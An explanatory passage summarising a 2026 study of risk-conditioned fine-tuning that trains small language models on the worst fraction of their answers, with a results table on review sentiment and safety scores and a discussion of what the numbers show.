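The opposite attitude suits the prevention of harmful answers, where a rare disaster matters more than the average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained to maximize the average reward over the worst fraction of their answers, which is CVaR for rewards. The main experiments use a very small model with 70 million parameters. In one task, it completes film reviews, and the reward is the probability that a classifier considers the review positive. In another, the reward is a safety score from a separate model, with higher scores for safer answers. The table gives the average reward within the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers, for models trained with three different values of the fraction.

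| Trained on the worst | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.84 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

On the film reviews, the most risk-averse model earns much more reward than the others in the tail and somewhat less on average over the worst 80%, as expected. The standard deviation across the five random trials is about 0.25 in each cell, so the gap of 0.10 in the worst 80% could easily be chance, but the gap of 0.37 in the tail is larger than the standard deviation.

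In the safety task, where the standard deviation is only about 0.2, the model trained on the worst 10% is far better in the tail and no worse in the broad average. The same is true of a third task, avoiding toxic text. Since the better tail didn't come with a worse average, these results are not evidence of a preference for the tail over the average. More likely, the worst answers were the most useful ones to learn from, and the model trained on the worst 90% had not fully optimized its own objective.

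Liu and colleagues mainly propose a single model that takes the fraction as an input, so that users can set the degree of risk aversion when they use it. After training on five fractions, it came close to separately trained models on the fractions in between. Its safety score in the worst 20% of answers was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for the separately trained models. The untrained model scored 0.98 when it was just told the desired risk level in the prompt.
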